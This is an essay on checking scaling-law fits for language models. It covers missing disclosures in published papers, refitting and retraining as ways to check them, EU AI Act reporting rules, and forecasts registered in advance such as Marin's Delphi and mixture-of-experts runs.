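An outsider has to repeat a scaling-law fit to check it, which requires the data and a record of the analyst's choices. Published papers often leave out both. *(Mis)Fitting*, a 2025 survey by Margaret Li, Sneha Kudugunta and Luke Zettlemoyer, covers 51 papers on language, vision, speech, recommendation systems and reinforcement learning. It gives no rule for choosing the papers, so its counts may not be typical of the field.

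| What the paper provides | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A fitted scaling law | 45 |
| A description of the training setup | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| A description of the evaluation | 29 |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or model checkpoints | 17 |

The survey's text gives the figure for analysis code as 19 of 42 papers, but its tables list 51, so the share is 19 of 51, or 37%. Fifteen papers don't explain how they count parameters or compute, and 23 don't describe how they optimised the fit. Six of the 51 fit no law and had no optimisation to describe, so at least 17 of the other 45 omit it. Many papers don't state how many data points they fitted. Most of those that do used fewer than 50, and one used four.

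Kaplan and colleagues, Hoffmann and colleagues and Meta's Llama 3 team wrote some of the most influential papers, but according to the survey's tables they released no training code, analysis code, checkpoints or scores. Readers can also misunderstand details that a paper does describe. The survey lists Hoffmann and colleagues as leaving embeddings out of their parameter counts, but Pearce and Song's explanation of the gap between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results depends on Hoffmann's counts including them.

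### Refitting the same runs in different ways

The three researchers also tested how much the missing details matter. They changed one choice at a time, using the recovered Chinchilla data, Porian and colleagues' runs, and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They report most results as plots, without numbers for the size of each effect.

The choice of runs could determine the ratio of tokens to parameters that a fitted law recommends. When one group of researchers kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the recommended ratio was below 18 at budgets above 10^22 FLOP, and it was above 22 when they kept only runs with at least 22. In their own data, dropping the models above about 100 million parameters also changed the recommended ratio a great deal, although it removed only 8 of 74 combinations of model size and training length.

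Someone who checks a published scaling law by starting the search from its published constants may simply get those constants back, even when a better fit exists. On the recovered Chinchilla data, a search that started from the published constants ended very close to them, although a search from the full grid of 4,500 starting points reached a lower value of the fitting criterion.

Whichever way the three researchers fitted Kaplan's coupled formula, the resulting law put the best amount of training data at a single data point. They suspect this is partly because Kaplan and colleagues reported so little about their procedure. By contrast, replacing a detailed count of compute with 6ND had no visible effect. Changing the fitting criterion usually mattered less than changing the runs, though the recommendations still varied widely.

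These refits are good evidence that the choices matter, but weak evidence about which ones are right. The three researchers often judge a fit by how close it comes to Hoffmann and colleagues' published law, which itself came from a faulty search. They also advise against searching for the best learning rate for each run, because this gave less stable fits than a fixed rate. But a stable fit can still be biased, as Porian and colleagues showed with badly tuned small models. The survey also suggests setting the learning rate by a formula based on model size, which is closer to what Porian and colleagues did.

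The survey lists the length of every training run, so readers can find a possible weakness in its data. The shortest runs last 100 steps, and the learning rate is warming up for the first 50 of them. Porian and colleagues found the same kind of fault in Kaplan's setup.

### The survey's checklist

*(Mis)Fitting* ends with a checklist of 24 questions in four groups. The first group covers the formula, its variables and constants, and the assumptions behind it. The second, on training, covers how many models the analyst trained, at which sizes and on what data, how they counted parameters and compute, and how settings such as the learning rate changed with scale. The third, on data collection, covers which checkpoints and test data they used and whether they smoothed or interpolated the losses. The last covers the fitting criterion, the optimiser and its settings, the starting values, any dropped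 points and any test of the finished law.

A paper can do well on such questions and still contain a serious mistake. According to the survey, Hoffmann and colleagues reported their optimiser, criterion, settings and starting values, and validated their law. Their search still stopped too early, partly because of its default stopping thresholds. A complete answer about settings would have included those thresholds, but without the code a reader cannot tell whether an answer is complete.

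The checklist also leaves out several things a checker needs. It covers whether the checkpoints are public, but not a table of losses, the values of the fitted constants, the final value of the criterion or the scale of the planned forecast.

### The minimum a checker needs

| Item | What it lets a checker do |
|---|---|
| Parameters, tokens, compute and loss of every run | Refit the data with any formula, criterion or optimiser |
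| Excluded runs, with reasons | Put them back and see how far the forecast moves |
| Rules for counting parameters and compute | Recalculate each run's position and compare it with other studies |
| Formula, including any constants held fixed | Look for other formulas that fit as well but predict something else |
| Criterion, its threshold, whether it is a sum or an average, and its final value | Score other constants, since a lower score proves that the search failed |
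| Optimiser, version, stopping thresholds and starting values | Repeat the search with stricter thresholds and see whether the constants change |
| Unrounded constants | Reproduce the predictions exactly |
| Resampling code | Repeat the error bars and see whether related runs were resampled together |
| Forecast point, test data, predicted value and interval | Calculate the extrapolation factor and score the forecast later |

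The table of runs is the most valuable item, because a checker can use it to redo the fit from scratch. It is also small, since a ladder of 240 runs needs only 240 rows. Without the table, the other items mostly let a reader judge whether the procedure was sensible. The list of excluded runs is the next most valuable, because a reader can't tell from the fit that a run is missing.

To check a trend fitted against calendar dates, readers need the same items, plus the models' release dates and the rule for deciding which models are at the frontier. METR's time horizons are a useful precedent for keeping some of the material private. Outsiders have refitted the results for its whole January 2026 suite, although most of the tasks are private. Keeping tasks private makes it harder for developers to train on them.

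### What developers have published

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a famous forecast that outsiders cannot check properly. The company fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c,

a power law with a floor, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results, and reported that the final loss matched it closely. The report includes a plot of the runs, with compute shown as a fraction of GPT-4's, but no table of losses and no fitted constants. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, training compute and data.

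OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. This was a sensible way to stop the model from scoring well by memorising the test, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement. Outsiders also cannot verify when OpenAI made the forecast, a problem that registering a forecast in advance would solve.

Meta disclosed more about Llama 3 in 2024. Its paper gives the compute budgets, the forecast point and a plot detailed enough for Czech and colleagues to recover the losses, but it rounds the constants too much for readers to reproduce the forecast from them.

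Academic groups sometimes release everything. Samir Gadre and colleagues published the experiments behind *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), which predicted a model's average error over many tasks from runs that used a twentieth of the compute. Lourie and colleagues used them to examine the individual tasks and found that most did not follow the expected trend. A forecast of the average can succeed even when the curves for many tasks are irregular, and readers could not have seen the irregular ones from the average alone.

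### What European rules cover

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate a model's training compute before the main run begins. If the estimate is over the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. They report the compute to two significant figures and explain how they estimated it. They can use the 6ND rule where it applies, or multiply the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved.

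The compute estimate should be accurate to within 30%. Under the Chinchilla constants, a 30% error in compute changes the predicted loss by about 0.01 at Chinchilla's scale and by about 0.004 on a run 300 times larger. The estimate would be precise enough for a useful test of a loss forecast, but the notification doesn't have to include any losses.

It also doesn't have to include the small runs. The guidelines exclude compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as compute used for exploratory research. This exclusion seems to cover most scaling ladders, because their models usually contribute nothing directly to the final one.

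A fit can affect a legal decision when a developer over the threshold argues that its model is not among the most advanced. The developer has to supply the evidence and should submit actual or forecast benchmark results. The guidelines mention scaling analyses as one basis for a forecast, but they don't call for the runs, the criterion or error bars. The developer benefits from a pessimistic forecast, and a fitted ceiling on benchmark scores that is slightly too low would provide one. The European Commission can reverse its decision if the information turns out to be substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

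Developers can also sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists examples of what signatories might report to the EU's AI Office. One is a description of "scaling laws that suggest novel ways of improving model capabilities". The description need not include data, and this example would not cover a fit that suggests no new way of improving capabilities.

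The code asks for more detail about forecasts of when capabilities will arrive. Signatories define levels of dangerous capability and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level their models have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties, though a few paragraphs of reasoning with no data could be enough. Another measure requires a safety margin that allows for errors in risk assessments, and Samwald and colleagues list the historical accuracy of similar assessments as one example of what to consider. A signatory that takes this seriously would have to keep its old forecasts and score them.

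The AI Office receives the signatories' safety frameworks and model reports almost entirely unredacted. Signatories publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive commercial information from them. Signatories also complete the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, but the AI Office sees the part meant for it only on request, and must state a legal basis and purpose when asking.

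Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties with fines. It can also request information and access to models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It might use such a request to obtain a scaling ladder. But neither the guidelines nor the code's safety measures specifically require developers to hand over the runs behind a forecast or the software used to fit them.

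### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. A ladder reveals which model sizes, amounts of data and training settings a company uses, and how quickly its recipe improves with compute. Even a few numbers can help outsiders infer others. The LessWrong post *Retrospective on GPT-4 Predictions After the Release of GPT-4* combined estimates of GPT-4's compute and loss with the Chinchilla results, and concluded that the model had 300 to 500 billion parameters. Such estimates are rough because loss changes little near the best model size, but a rival with exact figures could estimate the size more accurately.

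The points on one ladder are probably less useful to a rival than a comparison of ladders for several designs, though. A ladder costs little compared with the final run, so a well-funded rival can train its own, but from a comparison it could learn which ideas are worth copying. A developer could publish the ladder for the design it chose and keep the others private.

Publishing forecasts can also do harm. A predicted date for a dangerous capability might encourage competitors to race towards it, and investors might treat a forecast as a promise. Publishing a scaling law that reveals a new way of improving models would help everyone use it, including people with bad intentions. These are stronger arguments against publication than against confidential review. The code already provides for confidential treatment, and signatories' statements about future developments are understood to be subject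 to change.

Secrecy doesn't explain most of the omissions in the survey. The fitting criterion, optimiser settings, starting values and resampling code reveal almost nothing about a model, so even a company that keeps every loss value secret could publish them.

### Disclosing part of a fit

A developer can hide the absolute scale of its runs by dividing every compute figure by a secret number C₀, as OpenAI did in its plot by setting GPT-4's compute to 1. With u = C/C₀, the curve becomes

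L = E + K·(C₀u)^−γ = E + (K·C₀^−γ)·u^−γ.

Only the constant in front of the power changes. The floor, the exponent and every predicted loss stay the same, so a checker who has the losses and the values of u can refit the curve, repeat the bootstrap and calculate the extrapolation factor. However, the checker cannot audit the counting rules. The compute figures are also only weakly protected, because if one leaks, anyone with the values of u can calculate the rest.

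Publishing only the residuals hides the losses too, but a checker can still test a straight-line fit thoroughly. Each observation is the fitted line plus its residual, so a second line fitted to the residuals shows how far another method would move the original line. In the earlier five-point example, the least-squares residuals at x = 0 to 4 are 0.2, 0, −0.2, −0.4 and 0.4. The line that fits them with the smallest total absolute error is 0.2 − 0.2x, which equals −1.4 at x = 8. Least absolute deviations would therefore lower the forecast by 1.4 log10 units, a factor of about 25, and the checker can work this out without seeing the forecast or any of the error rates. The residuals and the x values also give the width of the prediction interval.

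Checking a curve with a floor requires more disclosure. If the analyst fitted the curve to raw losses by least squares, the checker needs every run's reducible loss, which is its raw loss minus the floor. The analyst can then keep only the height of the floor secret.

An independent auditor could see everything and publish only the refitted forecast, its interval and the effect of each choice. The code has a similar arrangement for safety testing, which gives outside evaluators access to models while protecting developers' commercial secrets. An auditor might still miss runs the developer left out. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* discusses how hard it is to verify both declared and undeclared training runs. Ladder runs are probably easier to hide because they are much smaller than those regulators worry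 about. To find them, the auditor would need the job records of the developer's computing clusters as well as its table of runs.

Delaying release makes the data less useful to rivals. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the largest runs will use 25 times as much compute two years after a ladder was built. The developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the data file with the original forecast, so that readers could later confirm that the file had not changed. With delayed release alone, outsiders would check the fit too late to inform any decision that relied on the forecast. An audit before the release could inform that decision, and the release would then let others check the auditor's work.

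## Replications and forecasts registered in advance

An outsider who has the data and a record of the analyst's choices can check a scaling-law fit in four ways. The costs below are based on a ladder with ten models at each of five budgets from 3×10^18 to 3×10^20 FLOP, a larger run of 10^23 FLOP, and chips that cost $2 an hour and perform 400 trillion operations a second.

| Check | Rough cost | Faults it can find | Faults it cannot find |
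|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the analyst's code on the same data | Minutes or hours on one computer | Misprints, unreported settings | Mistakes in the code itself |
| Refit the same data with other reasonable choices | A few days of an analyst's time | A failed search, a forecast that depends on one choice | Errors in the measured losses |
| Retrain the ladder | $6,000 | Seed noise, faulty training code, badly tuned small models | A change in the trend above the largest run |
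| Train a larger model and compare it with the forecast | $140,000 | A wrong forecast at that scale, whatever the cause | The reason for a miss, or errors that happen to cancel |

Refitting the data exposed the fault in the Chinchilla fit. Rerunning the original code would have reproduced the fault, because that code averaged the fitting criterion and used the default stopping thresholds. Kaplan's overlong warm-up affected the measured losses themselves, so finding it took new training runs, and exact copies of the old runs would have repeated the problem.

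Retraining on different hardware can also expose errors in the training code. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes an error that Marin found while testing its code on GPUs, after earlier runs on Google's TPU chips. In about one run in ten, at roughly one step in 10,000, the parameters of the model's last layer suddenly shrank because of a numerical error in a calculation split across chips. A reader who saw only the final losses could easily attribute an affected run's result to an unlucky random seed.

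### An outside rerun of prescriptive scaling

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (February 2026) estimates the highest benchmark score developers can expect from a given amount of training compute. It fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of released models so that about 98% of the scores lie below it. The fit minimises a smoothed version of the pinball loss, which penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it (0.98/0.02 = 49).

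An outside reproduction fitted the curves independently to the paper's public data and also ran the paper's public code from start to finish. Both calculations matched the paper's six estimates for models trained with 10^24 FLOP to within 0.05 percentage points. The reproduction also confirmed that a more flexible curve, with an error of 0.00393, fits the models hardly any better than the S-shaped one, with an error of 0.00408.

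Only the paper's own settings reproduced its estimates. With the other settings tried, the results differed by 0.65 to 33 percentage points. Some of these differences don't indicate a fragile fit, because a curve meant to have 90% of models below it estimates a different quantity from one meant to have 98% below it. But a reader who had to guess the settings could have got results far from the published figures.

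The rerun of *Prescriptive Scaling* showed that the published numbers follow from the published data and method. It did not train or test any language models, so it could not detect a wrong benchmark score or compute estimate in the data. Such errors matter more for this curve than for an average, because only about two in a group of 100 models should lie above the curve, and one inflated score near the top could move it noticeably.

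### Marin's Delphi forecast

Marin has published material for all four checks. Its registered forecast for a 10^23 FLOP run came from the Delphi suite, released in May 2026. The suite consists of that run and smaller models trained with the same recipe at budgets of 3×10^18 FLOP and up.

Marin reports that the largest model has 24.96 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens. Its training compute is 9.4×10^22 FLOP by the 6ND rule, about 310 times the largest budget in the ladder, 3×10^20 FLOP. The whole ladder used considerably more than one three-hundredth of the final run's compute, since a single model at the top budget already uses about that much. With ten models at each of the five budgets assumed above, the ladder would take about 4% of the compute of a 10^23 FLOP run.

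Marin also released the models, code that rebuilds the training data from public sources, and the data behind every figure in its report, with links to the training logs. It trained models at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP with several random seeds and left them out of the fit. Outsiders can therefore check whether the forecast error grows with scale and how it compares with the variation between seeds.

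*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* lets readers try some refits. It predicts the loss of Delphi models on mathematical text after further training on data mixtures. The fit uses budgets up to 3×10^20 FLOP and is tested at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. Readers can drop the largest budget from the fit and see the predictions get worse, or compare the curve with one that has no loss floor.

### How much a 0.2% error shows

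The Delphi forecast missed the loss by 0.2%. Under the published Chinchilla constants, that error is 0.004 in loss, or 1.3% of the reducible loss, and is equivalent to a change of about 9% in compute. Under Epoch AI's refitted constants, it is 1.9% of the reducible loss and equivalent to about 11% in compute. With the seed noise that Porian and colleagues assumed for RefinedWeb, even a perfect curve would often miss the loss of a single run by 0.1%.

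A small percentage error is impressive only if simpler methods do worse. Suppose that the true loss follows the published Chinchilla law, and that a forecaster has data from 3×10^18 to 3×10^20 FLOP. At 10^23 FLOP, four simpler forecasts would have these errors:

| Forecast | Error in loss |
|---|---|
| No improvement beyond the largest budget | +23% |
| Power law without a floor, through the smallest and largest budgets | −14% |
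| Power law without a floor, with the slope at the largest budget | −7% |
| Floor and exponent from Epoch AI's refit, matched to the loss at the largest budget | +2% |

An error of 0.2% is much smaller than any of these. The last forecast is the most accurate of them, though it borrows another study's curve and uses only one number from the ladder. A forecaster who comes within 1% has only halved that forecast's error.

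Marin's accurate forecast is also informative because the ladder was compatible with a wide range of forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei found near-equivalent fits to it that differed by a factor of at least 14 in compute, which at 10^23 FLOP corresponds to about 0.105 in loss under the Chinchilla constants. A forecast picked at random from a range that wide would have come within 0.004 of the result about one time in 13. The accuracy of Marin's forecast is fair evidence that its method did better than a random choice among the curves. It is much weaker evidence for the fitted floor or for a forecast at another 300 times the compute, because curves that agree at 10^23 FLOP can diverge at higher compute.

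Testing the loss forecast also does not test Marin's forecasts of benchmark scores, which need a second fit. Marin first predicts smooth measures, such as the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and then converts them into scores with an S-shaped curve fitted to other developers' models. Below about 10^21 FLOP, the scores stay near chance. Even a perfect loss forecast could lead to a poor benchmark forecast if probabilities relate to scores differently in Delphi's models than in the models used to fit the curve.

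### A forecast that the model beat

Marin's next registered forecast was for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters for each token. Training it also took about 10^23 FLOP. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the model beat the registered loss of 2.252. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, describes the result as within 1% of the forecast. Together, the two accounts put the final loss between about 2.23 and 2.252.

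A forecast is still wrong if the model does better than predicted. If the predicted loss was 1% too high, the run did as well as the fitted curve would have predicted for about 60% more compute, using the Chinchilla constants. A chip buyer may not mind this error, but a safety team that uses the forecast to decide which precautions a model needs should, because the model is more capable than the team planned for.

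The team needed a new ladder for the new model because Delphi's scaling law did not apply to the new recipe. Hall estimates that this recipe has a theoretical speed advantage of 6.7 times over Delphi's. Under the Chinchilla constants, 6.7 times the compute lowers the loss at this scale by about 0.08, or 4%. The error of Delphi's law would therefore have been roughly 20 times as large on the new model as on Delphi's own, even if both losses were measured on the same text.

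Marin's largest model, with 535 billion parameters and 23 billion active, finished pretraining on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens, or about 2.5×10^24 FLOP. The team had registered a forecast of the model's result on Paloma, a standard benchmark, based on runs 300 times smaller. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the forecast is a "lower bound on performance" because the team planned to improve the model during training. A lower bound is a much weaker claim than a point forecast, because a forecaster can make it safer by choosing a more pessimistic number. Beating the bound by a wide margin also doesn't show how accurate the fitted curve was.

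### What a registration should contain

These cases suggest that before training starts, a developer should list the runs in the fit, give the cut-off date for adding runs, and state whether it used any early results from the run it is forecasting. For a trend fitted against release dates, the cut-off is the last model included. The developer should also freeze the code that turns the data into the forecast, so that the formula and criterion cannot be changed later. It should disclose the rest of the fit as it would for any other.

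The registration has to define the result as carefully as the forecast. Training loss depends on the training text, and Dial warns that the losses of two earlier Marin models are not directly comparable because one was trained on more code, which is easier to predict. Measuring loss on a fixed test text avoids this problem. The developer should name that text, the checkpoint to be tested and any averaging over seeds or steps.

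A point forecast needs a prediction interval, and the registration should say how to score it. One suitable rule for a 90% interval from l to u is

score = (u − l) + 20 × (distance of the result outside the interval),

where lower is better. For other intervals, the multiplier is 2 divided by the probability left outside. Suppose that the mixture-of-experts model had finished at 2.235. An interval of 2.242 to 2.262 would score 0.02 + 20 × 0.007 = 0.16. A wider interval of 2.202 to 2.302 contains the result and would score 0.10, but one from 1.752 to 2.752 would score 1.00. Forecasters get the best average score by giving the interval they actually believe. The registration should also include a simple rival forecast, such as the borrowed curve above, and score it in the same way.

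A forecast registered in advance needs a rule for changes made during training, because large runs often change. The Marin team started Marin 32B, an earlier model, intending to adjust it during training, and reports unstable loss between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps. Hall recalls that the team then had to alter the model's architecture and move it to more reliable hardware. During the 535-billion-parameter run, the team twice changed the data mixture and twice lengthened the model's context, the amount of text it can process at once.

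The developer can include planned changes in the forecast. If it makes an unplanned change, it should keep the original forecast on the record, describe the change and register a new forecast before continuing. Readers can then score both forecasts, although the change may explain an error in the original. Forecasts for a few intermediate checkpoints would also help, since those for checkpoints before the change would still be a fair test.

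An aborted run should stay on the record with its last loss and the reason it stopped. If the developer stopped the run because its loss was too high, the forecast should count as a miss. Otherwise, developers could keep a perfect record by abandoning runs that were going badly.

Marin posted the forecast for its largest model as a comment in its own GitHub repository. The comment has a public date, but the project controls the repository, so a copy in an independent archive would be better evidence that nobody had edited the forecast.

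### Forecasts that nobody hears about

Registration is much less useful if developers publicise only their successes. Suppose ten laboratories each make a private forecast with a one-in-13 chance of coming within 0.2%, as in the random choice above. The chance that at least one succeeds is 55%, and if only successful laboratories publish, readers will not see the failed forecasts. OpenAI reported its GPT-4 forecast after the model was finished, so outsiders cannot tell how many similar forecasts failed.

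This objection applies less to Marin, which announces its forecasts before the results and lets the public follow its large runs live. Marin also documents all its experiments, including its mistakes, as GitHub issues, so outsiders can count its attempts as well as its successes.

The choice of which model to train can still favour accurate forecasts. Dial explains that the team wanted an architecture it was confident would scale predictably. Two earlier mixture-of-experts models had finished within 1% of their loss targets, and a design very different from theirs needed a larger advantage to justify the risk. This caution is sensible for a small team with one chance to use its chips, but it means the forecasts show how well Marin can predict conservative designs. A company that tries a new architecture at full scale should expect larger errors.

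Forecasts of benchmark scores by date have a similar problem. *AI forecasting two years in* found that experts did better than the author had expected based on the previous year, and suggests that people who register forecasts may be more accurate than their colleagues. The experts may also have put in more effort, since the new forecasts were numerical and carried a small financial reward for accuracy, while the earlier impression of experts came from informal conversations.

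Published failures help readers estimate how often such forecasts fail. *The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026), a self-published audit of AI forecasts, reports that a prediction Saks had registered failed, with a ratio of 1.285 against a required minimum of 2.3. A public register could make such reports routine by giving each forecaster a deadline for posting the result and listing the forecast as unresolved if they miss it.
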